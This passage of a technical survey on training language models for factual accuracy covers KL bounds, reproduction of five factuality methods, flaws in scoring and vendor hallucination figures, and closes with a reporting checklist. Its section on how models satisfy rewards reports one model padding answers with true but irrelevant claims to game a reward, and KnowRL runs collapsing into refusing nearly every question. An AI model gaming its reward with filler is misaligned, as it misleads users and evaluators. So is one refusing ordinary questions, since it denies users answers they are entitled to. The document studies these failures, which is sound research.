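where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. To get from outputs to stored facts, they assume that the stored share $S$ depends only on the model's output probabilities, and that it changes by at most $L_S$ times the change in those probabilities. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) then gives

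$$|S(\theta) - S(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le L_S\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

They use this to explain why style-debiased DPO would improve access and leave stored facts mostly alone.

The derivation is sound, but the bound is very loose at realistic settings. If a 16-point gain in accuracy raises the average reward by 0.16 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL divergence can be as large as 1.6. With $L_S$ equal to 1, the stored share could then change by as much as 89 percentage points. *Beyond Reasoning* used a $\beta$ of 0.001, which allows a divergence of 160, so the bound sets no limit on the change. The divergence would have to stay below 0.005 to guarantee that the stored share changes by no more than five points.

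The same is true of single answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would rise to 96 per cent, but one with a probability of one in a million would reach only about 2 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the penalty would hardly hold back either answer. In practice, the limit is that reinforcement learning can't reward an answer until the model samples it.

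Hidden knowledge is a problem for the assumption about storage, because if a model never produces a fact in 1,000 samples, erasing the fact would barely change its output probabilities, and the bound would count almost nothing as lost. Yamamoto and Kawahara also point out that the bound applies to the ideal solution, and that a real model can overshoot it when training goes on too long. They treat the small effect of their preference training on general benchmarks as support for the argument, not proof. The experiments are a better reason than the bound to think preference training mostly changes access.

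### Writing facts with a preference loss

Some researchers use preference training to add facts to a model on purpose. Ghosal and colleagues described a shortcut in which a model gives a common answer for an obscure subject. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) attribute this shortcut to imbalanced pretraining data. They train the model to make the common wrong answer less likely and the right answer more likely.

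For each question, they made five preference pairs, each with the right answer as the chosen one and a rejected answer from the 20 that the model gave most often to questions of that type. They trained with the DPO loss plus the ordinary next-token loss on the right answer. They then used beam search, which keeps a set number of the most probable answers (here 50), to check whether the right answer was among them. The table shows results for the base version of Qwen3 4B on PopQA and on another set of questions built from Wikidata.

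| Training | PopQA: accuracy | Right answer among 50 | Wikidata: accuracy | Right answer among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| DPO loss only | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

Training with both losses more than doubled the share of PopQA questions with the right answer among the 50 candidates. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by contrast, the untrained model could usually reach the same answers if it drew enough samples. The PopQA gain looks much more like new knowledge, but most of it came from the next-token loss, which is ordinary imitation and has no KL limit. The DPO loss on its own made right answers less likely to appear among the candidates on both question sets. On Wikidata, accuracy rose by 13 points while the share of right answers among the 50 candidates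 fell by almost 20, a drop that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

The two losses worked better together than either did alone. The difference was largest for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on PopQA fell from 23.7 to 13.4 per cent with only the next-token loss but rose to 50.2 per cent with both.

Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the model on the same questions they trained it on. Their version of PopQA has 12,518 questions, and they describe repeating it three times to get 38,000 training examples, which would use every question. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can memorise a set of facts, but it doesn't show whether the model can use them when the question is worded differently, or whether training improved its recall of anything else.

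They also argue that such training belongs in pretraining because models learn new facts less readily after post-training. Their results support this only modestly, because the instruct version of Qwen3 4B gained 22.5 points on PopQA, nearly as much as the base version's 24.6. The combined training lowered the base model's MMLU score only slightly, from 52.4 to 52.0 per cent, but lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8 to 66.1.

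### A test protocol

No single study has yet separated added knowledge, improved access and changed behaviour, but a developer could do so by combining methods from existing studies. The developer would have to do most of the work before training, because the test depends on knowing what the original model could do.

1. **Divide the facts into three groups.** One group goes into the training data. The second stays out, and shares neither facts nor answers with the first. The third consists of facts from after the model's pretraining ended, which it can't hold.
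2. **Sample repeatedly.** Draw several hundred answers to every question before and after training. If the right answer never appears in 128 samples, its probability could still be as high as 2.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 1,000 samples, that limit falls to 0.3 per cent.
3. **Paraphrase.** Ask for each fact in several ways, including some unlike the training questions. A model that has memorised the answer to one string of words will often fail on the others.
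4. **Score the meaning of the answer.** In *Inside-Out*, exact matching found only 19 to 40 per cent of the right answers that a careful judge should have accepted. People should mark a sample from both stages, using the same questions each time and without knowing which model wrote which answer.
5. **Measure guessing.** Accuracy on the third group of facts shows how often the model guesses right. As a second check, train another copy of the model with the right answers shuffled among questions of the same type, so that it learns which answers are common but not which subjects they belong to. Report results separately for facts that are easy to guess, such as countries and occupations, and hard to guess, such as spouses and authors.
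6. **Require an answer.** Run the test once with abstention allowed and once with an instruction always to give a best guess.
7. **Include questions the rater gets wrong.** Choose facts that the original model nearly always states correctly but for which the rater is known to believe something false. Leave them out of training.

Only questions that the rater gets wrong can distinguish an honest model from one that predicts the rater's beliefs. The original model must also know the right answer, since otherwise a false answer after training might only repeat a misconception from pretraining. If the model switches from the right answer to the rater's false one after training, it has probably learned to follow the rater.

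| Result after training | Most likely effect |
|---|---|
| Gains on the training facts that hold up under new wordings, and little gain elsewhere | New knowledge |
| Gains on untrained facts, including hard-to-guess ones, mainly where some earlier samples were right | Better access |
| Similar gains on facts the model can't hold, or after training on shuffled answers | Better guessing |
| Gains that disappear when the model has to answer every question | Better signalling of uncertainty |
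| Gains that shrink when the scoring tolerates different wordings | Closer fit to the expected format |
| Right answers replaced by the rater's false beliefs | Closer fit to the rater |

Several of these results can occur together, so estimating the size of each effect is more useful than looking for a single cause. Suppose accuracy on untrained facts rises by 16 points when an automatic judge grades the answers, but by 10 when people do. If accuracy on facts the model can't hold also rises by 2 points, guessing could explain up to 2 of those 10, which leaves at least 8 for better access. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points on each accuracy figure, so measuring a 2-point effect would require a larger test.

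## Checking whether a reported gain in factuality is real

Most factual alignment methods come with their own choice of model, questions, fact checker and score, so we can't tell from the published figures which method works best, or how much of a gain comes from the way it was measured. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods and compare them under the same conditions. FLAME and FactAlign learn from labelled answers. FLAME uses DPO pairs, and FactAlign also labels single sentences. The other three methods use reinforcement learning. KnowRL rewards short correct answers and abstentions, FactGRPO (Amatya and colleagues' name) uses Chen and colleagues' reward for long answers, and FAITH adds an estimate of what the model knows.

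### How FAITH works

FAITH, by Dong and colleagues, tells the model how well it seems to know an answer before it replies. To estimate this, the model answers each training question six times, and a program sorts the question into one of four states:

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one is right** | Known and "honest" | Known but not "honest" |
| **None is right** | Unknown but "honest" | Unknown and not "honest" |

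Honesty here means only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all six times also counts as "honest".

The method writes the state into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on correct answers. It then trains the model with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus an adjustment of +2, +1, −1 or −2 that depends on the state. When the model is used, a second model predicts the state from the question, and a third can correct the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

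Dong and colleagues measure precision as the share of known questions that the model gets right. For Llama 3 8B, average precision over three question sets rose from 61.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 72.3 per cent after fine-tuning with the states in the prompt. PPO raised it to 73.8 and the Wikipedia step to 74.3, so reinforcement learning added only 1.5 of the 12.8 points gained.

The published reward also gives the model no incentive to abstain. Its bonus depends on the question's state, which is the same whatever the model answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" receive the same bonus. The break-even formula for abstaining gives a threshold of zero, so the model should always guess.

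### Rebuilding the methods in their original settings

Amatya and colleagues used the released code, data and models where available. FLAME's code was never public, and for other methods the code sometimes didn't match the paper. The team wrote to all five research groups about the discrepancies, but only the FAITH group had replied before the team published.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
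|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead over standard training, biography precision | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy when attempting | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
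| FactGRPO | True claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, PPO stage | Precision on known questions | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced completely, but they fell short in different ways. FLAME's lead in factuality shrank by about half, and its claim to be as helpful as standard training did not reproduce. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference.

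FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one. It scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the Llama 3 8B model it started from, with 6 per cent more supported claims per answer and 19 per cent fewer unsupported ones. The retrained version used a smaller model, Gemma 2B, and left out the general preference data that the original mixed in. That omission probably explains why the retrained version showed no gain, since the gain also vanished without that data in the original paper.

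KnowRL's result reproduced, but the trained model gave fewer right answers. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the model before training declined 10.2 per cent and got nine of the 449 it attempted right (2.0 per cent). After KnowRL training, it declined 93 per cent and got two of the 35 it attempted right (5.7 per cent), so its accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled. It also gave about 400 fewer wrong answers, and many users would prefer it for that, but the model became more cautious without gaining knowledge or better access to it.

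KnowRL's released configuration sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper, and every retraining run that used it ended with the model refusing nearly every question. Runs that skipped the initial supervised stage ended the same way. With the paper's learning rate and the supervised stage, refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent.

FAITH's PPO stage raised precision clearly on one question set and slightly on two others, but lowered it on the fourth. The model almost never refused, even though the estimator classed between 17 and 56 per cent of the questions as unknown. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding appropriate refusals, but a model trained on the published formula would also almost never refuse.

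### Five methods on one model

To compare the five methods directly, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one. The "untrained" model in the tables is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it, after ordinary post-training. GPT-4o graded the short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right |
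|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

None of the improvements in accuracy is statistically significant. FactGRPO has the most right answers on SimpleQA, but it more than tripled the number of wrong ones. FLAME's accuracy barely changed, but it gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the untrained model scores −120, FLAME −85, FactGRPO −482 and FAITH −902.

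The large losses on TruthfulQA happened during supervised fine-tuning. After that stage alone, FactGRPO scored 23.6 per cent and FAITH 16.5. In every method with a separate supervised stage, the next stage changed short-answer accuracy by less than a percentage point. Amatya and colleagues found no clear difference between reinforcement learning and training on fixed preference data.

For long answers, VeriScore checked the claims against web search results, and a language model then marked which ones were relevant to the prompt. These are the results for 490 biographies, where an asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model. (The researchers did not test the claim counts.)

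| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 0.291* |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342* |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 0.036* |

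FAITH has the highest precision because it generates very little text. Training on short quiz answers in its supervised stage cut the average biography from 274 words to three.

That leaves FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1 on biographies as the only possible improvement. The gain didn't carry over to Alpaca-Fact, a set of 248 general fact-seeking prompts, where FactGRPO scored 0.489 on the same measure and the untrained model scored 0.500. Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to have produced the biography gain. Before the relevance filter, supervised fine-tuning alone raised F1 from 0.370 to 0.394, and after the full training it was 0.383.

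### How models can satisfy the rewards

The main term in the FactGRPO reward is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one, regardless of what the claims are about. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained with this reward replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term, the score for an answer with 13 claims that are all supported (13/14). A plain "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0. The reward therefore encourages filler when the model knows nothing about the person in the question.

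When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model described the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and received a factual score of 0.67. Amatya and colleagues had accidentally left the relevance term out of this run. They retrained with it and found no measurable difference. The term adds at most 0.1 for a relevant answer, too little to outweigh a page of true but useless statements.

The evidence that training made this worse is weaker. About 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, at the low end of the 36 to 46 per cent range for models that answered at length. The average reward also barely rose during the first run, so the model can't have learned to exploit it much. In Chen and colleagues' own full-length training, the model padded its answers when nothing checked relevance, which is better evidence that training can cause the problem.

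FAITH rewards brevity in a different way. Its reward model is trained on labels that count an answer as correct if the reference answer contains it, so an incomplete answer like "Bush" is labelled correct when the reference is "George W. Bush". However, the short fine-tuning targets explain the three-word biographies more directly.

Much of KnowRL's reward stops working outside quiz questions. One part checks for formatting tags, which the model never produced on open-ended prompts. Another needs a title to look up a Wikipedia page, and open-ended prompts don't supply one. Only the part where a language model judges the answer still gave a signal, and KnowRL's biographies became longer and less precise.

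Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because all the others lacked the required tags and received the fixed penalty of −1. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above the FLAME model's. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both ranked FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, but none of the benchmarks supports that order. A developer could run this check before training, since a reward that misranks existing answers is unlikely to improve new ones.

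### Changing a score without changing the answers

The scores themselves are also easy to move. Each row below compares two ways of scoring the same answers.

| Change in scoring | Score affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH, Alpaca-Fact precision | 10% → 78% |
| Count only relevant claims | Untrained model, Alpaca-Fact precision | 62% → 49% |
| Check against Wikipedia, not the web | Untrained model, biography precision | 35% → 14% |
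| Raise $K$ from 14 to 29 | Untrained model, biography F1@K | 0.398 → 0.331 |
| Grade with gpt-oss-120b, not GPT-4o | Untrained model, TruthfulQA accuracy | 42% → 47% |

The first row reflects Amatya and colleagues' choice to set VeriScore's precision to zero when an answer contains no claims, where it would otherwise be undefined. The two figures imply that only about 13 per cent of FAITH's answers contained any claims.

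Changes in how claims are checked can alter a comparison between models because they don't affect every model equally. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the untrained model with web search as the evidence but above it with Wikipedia, significantly so in FactGRPO's case. A researcher who used only Wikipedia would have concluded that the training improved factuality.

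The recall part of F1@K should compare an answer with everything worth saying on the subject, but no one has a list of that. VeriScore instead sets the recall constant $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers it is scoring, so the target depends on which models are compared. In Amatya and colleagues' work, the median for biographies ranged from 5, when the pool included five versions of FAITH, to 29 for one model alone.

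Suppose an answer makes 24 claims, of which 12 are supported, so its precision is 0.5. With $K$ at 14, its recall is 12/14, or 0.857, and

$$\mathrm{F1@14} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.857}{0.5 + 0.857} = 0.63$$

With $K$ at 29, recall is 12/29, or 0.414, and

$$\mathrm{F1@29} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.414}{0.5 + 0.414} = 0.45$$

A shorter answer with seven claims, all supported, scores 0.67 at the lower $K$, above the longer answer, and 0.39 at the higher $K$, below it. Chen and colleagues had already objected to dividing by a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reported the number of supported claims instead.

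FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 depends on the constant $K$. Amatya and colleagues had fixed $K$ at 20 using an earlier set of models. Adding the repeated FactGRPO run to that set raised the median to 23, and with $K = 23$ the gain was no longer significant.

Splitting an answer into claims adds noise too. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It also counted bare song titles as supported claims. In another case, it counted twice the statement that a woman was a community leader, because the two versions were worded slightly differently.

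### What the negative result doesn't rule out

The comparison shows that these five training runs achieved little, but it doesn't show that the five methods don't work. FactGRPO is the clearest case. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and predicted before testing that it would fall far short. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones fixed, while Chen and colleagues trained the whole model. Both used the same learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one. The reward stayed almost flat throughout, so the model they tested had hardly begun to learn.

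FLAME was at a particular disadvantage in the common comparison. It avoids training a model on unfamiliar facts by having the model write its own fine-tuning answers, but here the 8-billion-parameter model learned from answers that Llama 2 70B had written. FLAME and FAITH were also designed for pretrained models, which have more room to improve than the model used here, which Meta had already tuned.

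Each method had only one training run, on one model of modest size. The significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in training, so a second run might reorder the methods. But the tests were sensitive enough to detect a change of 0.017 in F1, so they would have detected a gain close to the published ones.

The checker is a further source of error. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, using the same search results but without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, 97 per cent of the claims that VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were 35 per cent of those it had rejected. Applied to the untrained model's biographies, these rates would raise precision from 35 to about 57 per cent. They also imply that VeriScore recognises only about 60 per cent of supported claims, so a real gain of ten points would show up as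 about six. (These are rough estimates, since the audit sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and left out those on which the two people disagreed.)

A faulty checker could therefore hide a small improvement. But it can't explain why FactGRPO's gain on biographies shrank from 21 points to one, because Chen and colleagues also measured their gain with VeriScore. The short training run is a much better explanation. The relevance filter has a similar fault. The two people agreed that only 55 per cent of the claims it removed were irrelevant, so the models probably produced less filler than the filtered scores suggest.

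### Factuality figures for current models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish enough for this kind of analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports one hallucination test, based on ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models spent little time reasoning.

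Neither measure counts abstentions, so a model could improve on both by declining to answer more often. It could also improve by writing shorter answers. If each claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, 18 per cent of ten-claim answers contain at least one error, compared with 45 per cent of thirty-claim answers.

The choice of conversations may also favour a new model. Two equally accurate models might each get ten questions in a hundred wrong, four of them the same. On a test made up of the ten questions the first model missed, the first would get all ten wrong and the second only four. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, part of Astra's lead would be due to this selection. The card does warn that error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use.

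Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rates in the launch announcement changed twice. The announcement first gave 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2 and 9.4 per cent, and then the original figures again. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2 per cent would have a margin of error of 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000. Astra's lead over its predecessor would be clear in either case, but the difference between 2 and 4.2 per cent would be much harder to interpret with 500 items.

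OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, still list only the test on flagged conversations under hallucinations. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in its account of the GPT-6.2 launch, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), that developers who tried the model in November complained that it hallucinated more. Such complaints can't establish whether the hallucination rate rose.

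Anthropic's reporting is more informative about abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview from earlier in 2026, describes three tests without web access that count correct, incorrect and unsure answers separately. The main score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview was right 60.1 per cent of the time, unsure 12.9 per cent and wrong the remaining 27 per cent, for a net score of 33.

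Scores from the SimpleQA experiments by Kalai and colleagues imply that Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google has since replaced, answered 28 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined only about 1 per cent. It therefore guessed almost every time it was unsure. The Anthropic figures come from different questions, so comparing them with Google's doesn't show which model knows more.

OpenAI discloses even less about training. The Astra card says that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, and that they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* adds that OpenAI trained those models with "similar methods" to Astra's. Neither description mentions a reward for factual answers or a penalty for abstaining. Astra's improvement could come from more knowledge, better access, longer reasoning or greater caution, and outsiders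 cannot tell these apart.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a factuality gain should include enough for a reader to rule out the simpler explanations:

1. **Right, wrong and declined answers as separate counts.** Give them for the model before and after training, and add a run in which the model must always answer.
2. **The number of claims in long answers.** Report supported and unsupported claims, the share of answers with no claims, and precision with and without irrelevant claims.
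3. **Any recall constant, fixed in advance.** State how the researchers chose $K$ and show the ranking at several values.
4. **Each training stage on its own.** Compare the starting model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model, so that the last stage doesn't get credit for the first.
5. **A second judge and a second source of evidence.** Neither should have supplied the training reward.
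6. **Measurement noise.** Score all models in the same session, and score one of them twice.
7. **Several training runs.** Give the number of test items and the margin of error, and say whether the margin covers differences between runs.
8. **A human check of accepted and rejected claims.** Weight the sample to match the real proportions, and use the error rates to estimate how large a gain the checker could have missed.
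9. **The exact reward and training budget.** Publish the learning rate, the number of steps and code that matches the paper, along with the reward's ranking of answers from before training.
10. **The origin of the questions.** Say when and how the researchers collected them, and whether an earlier model's mistakes determined the selection.
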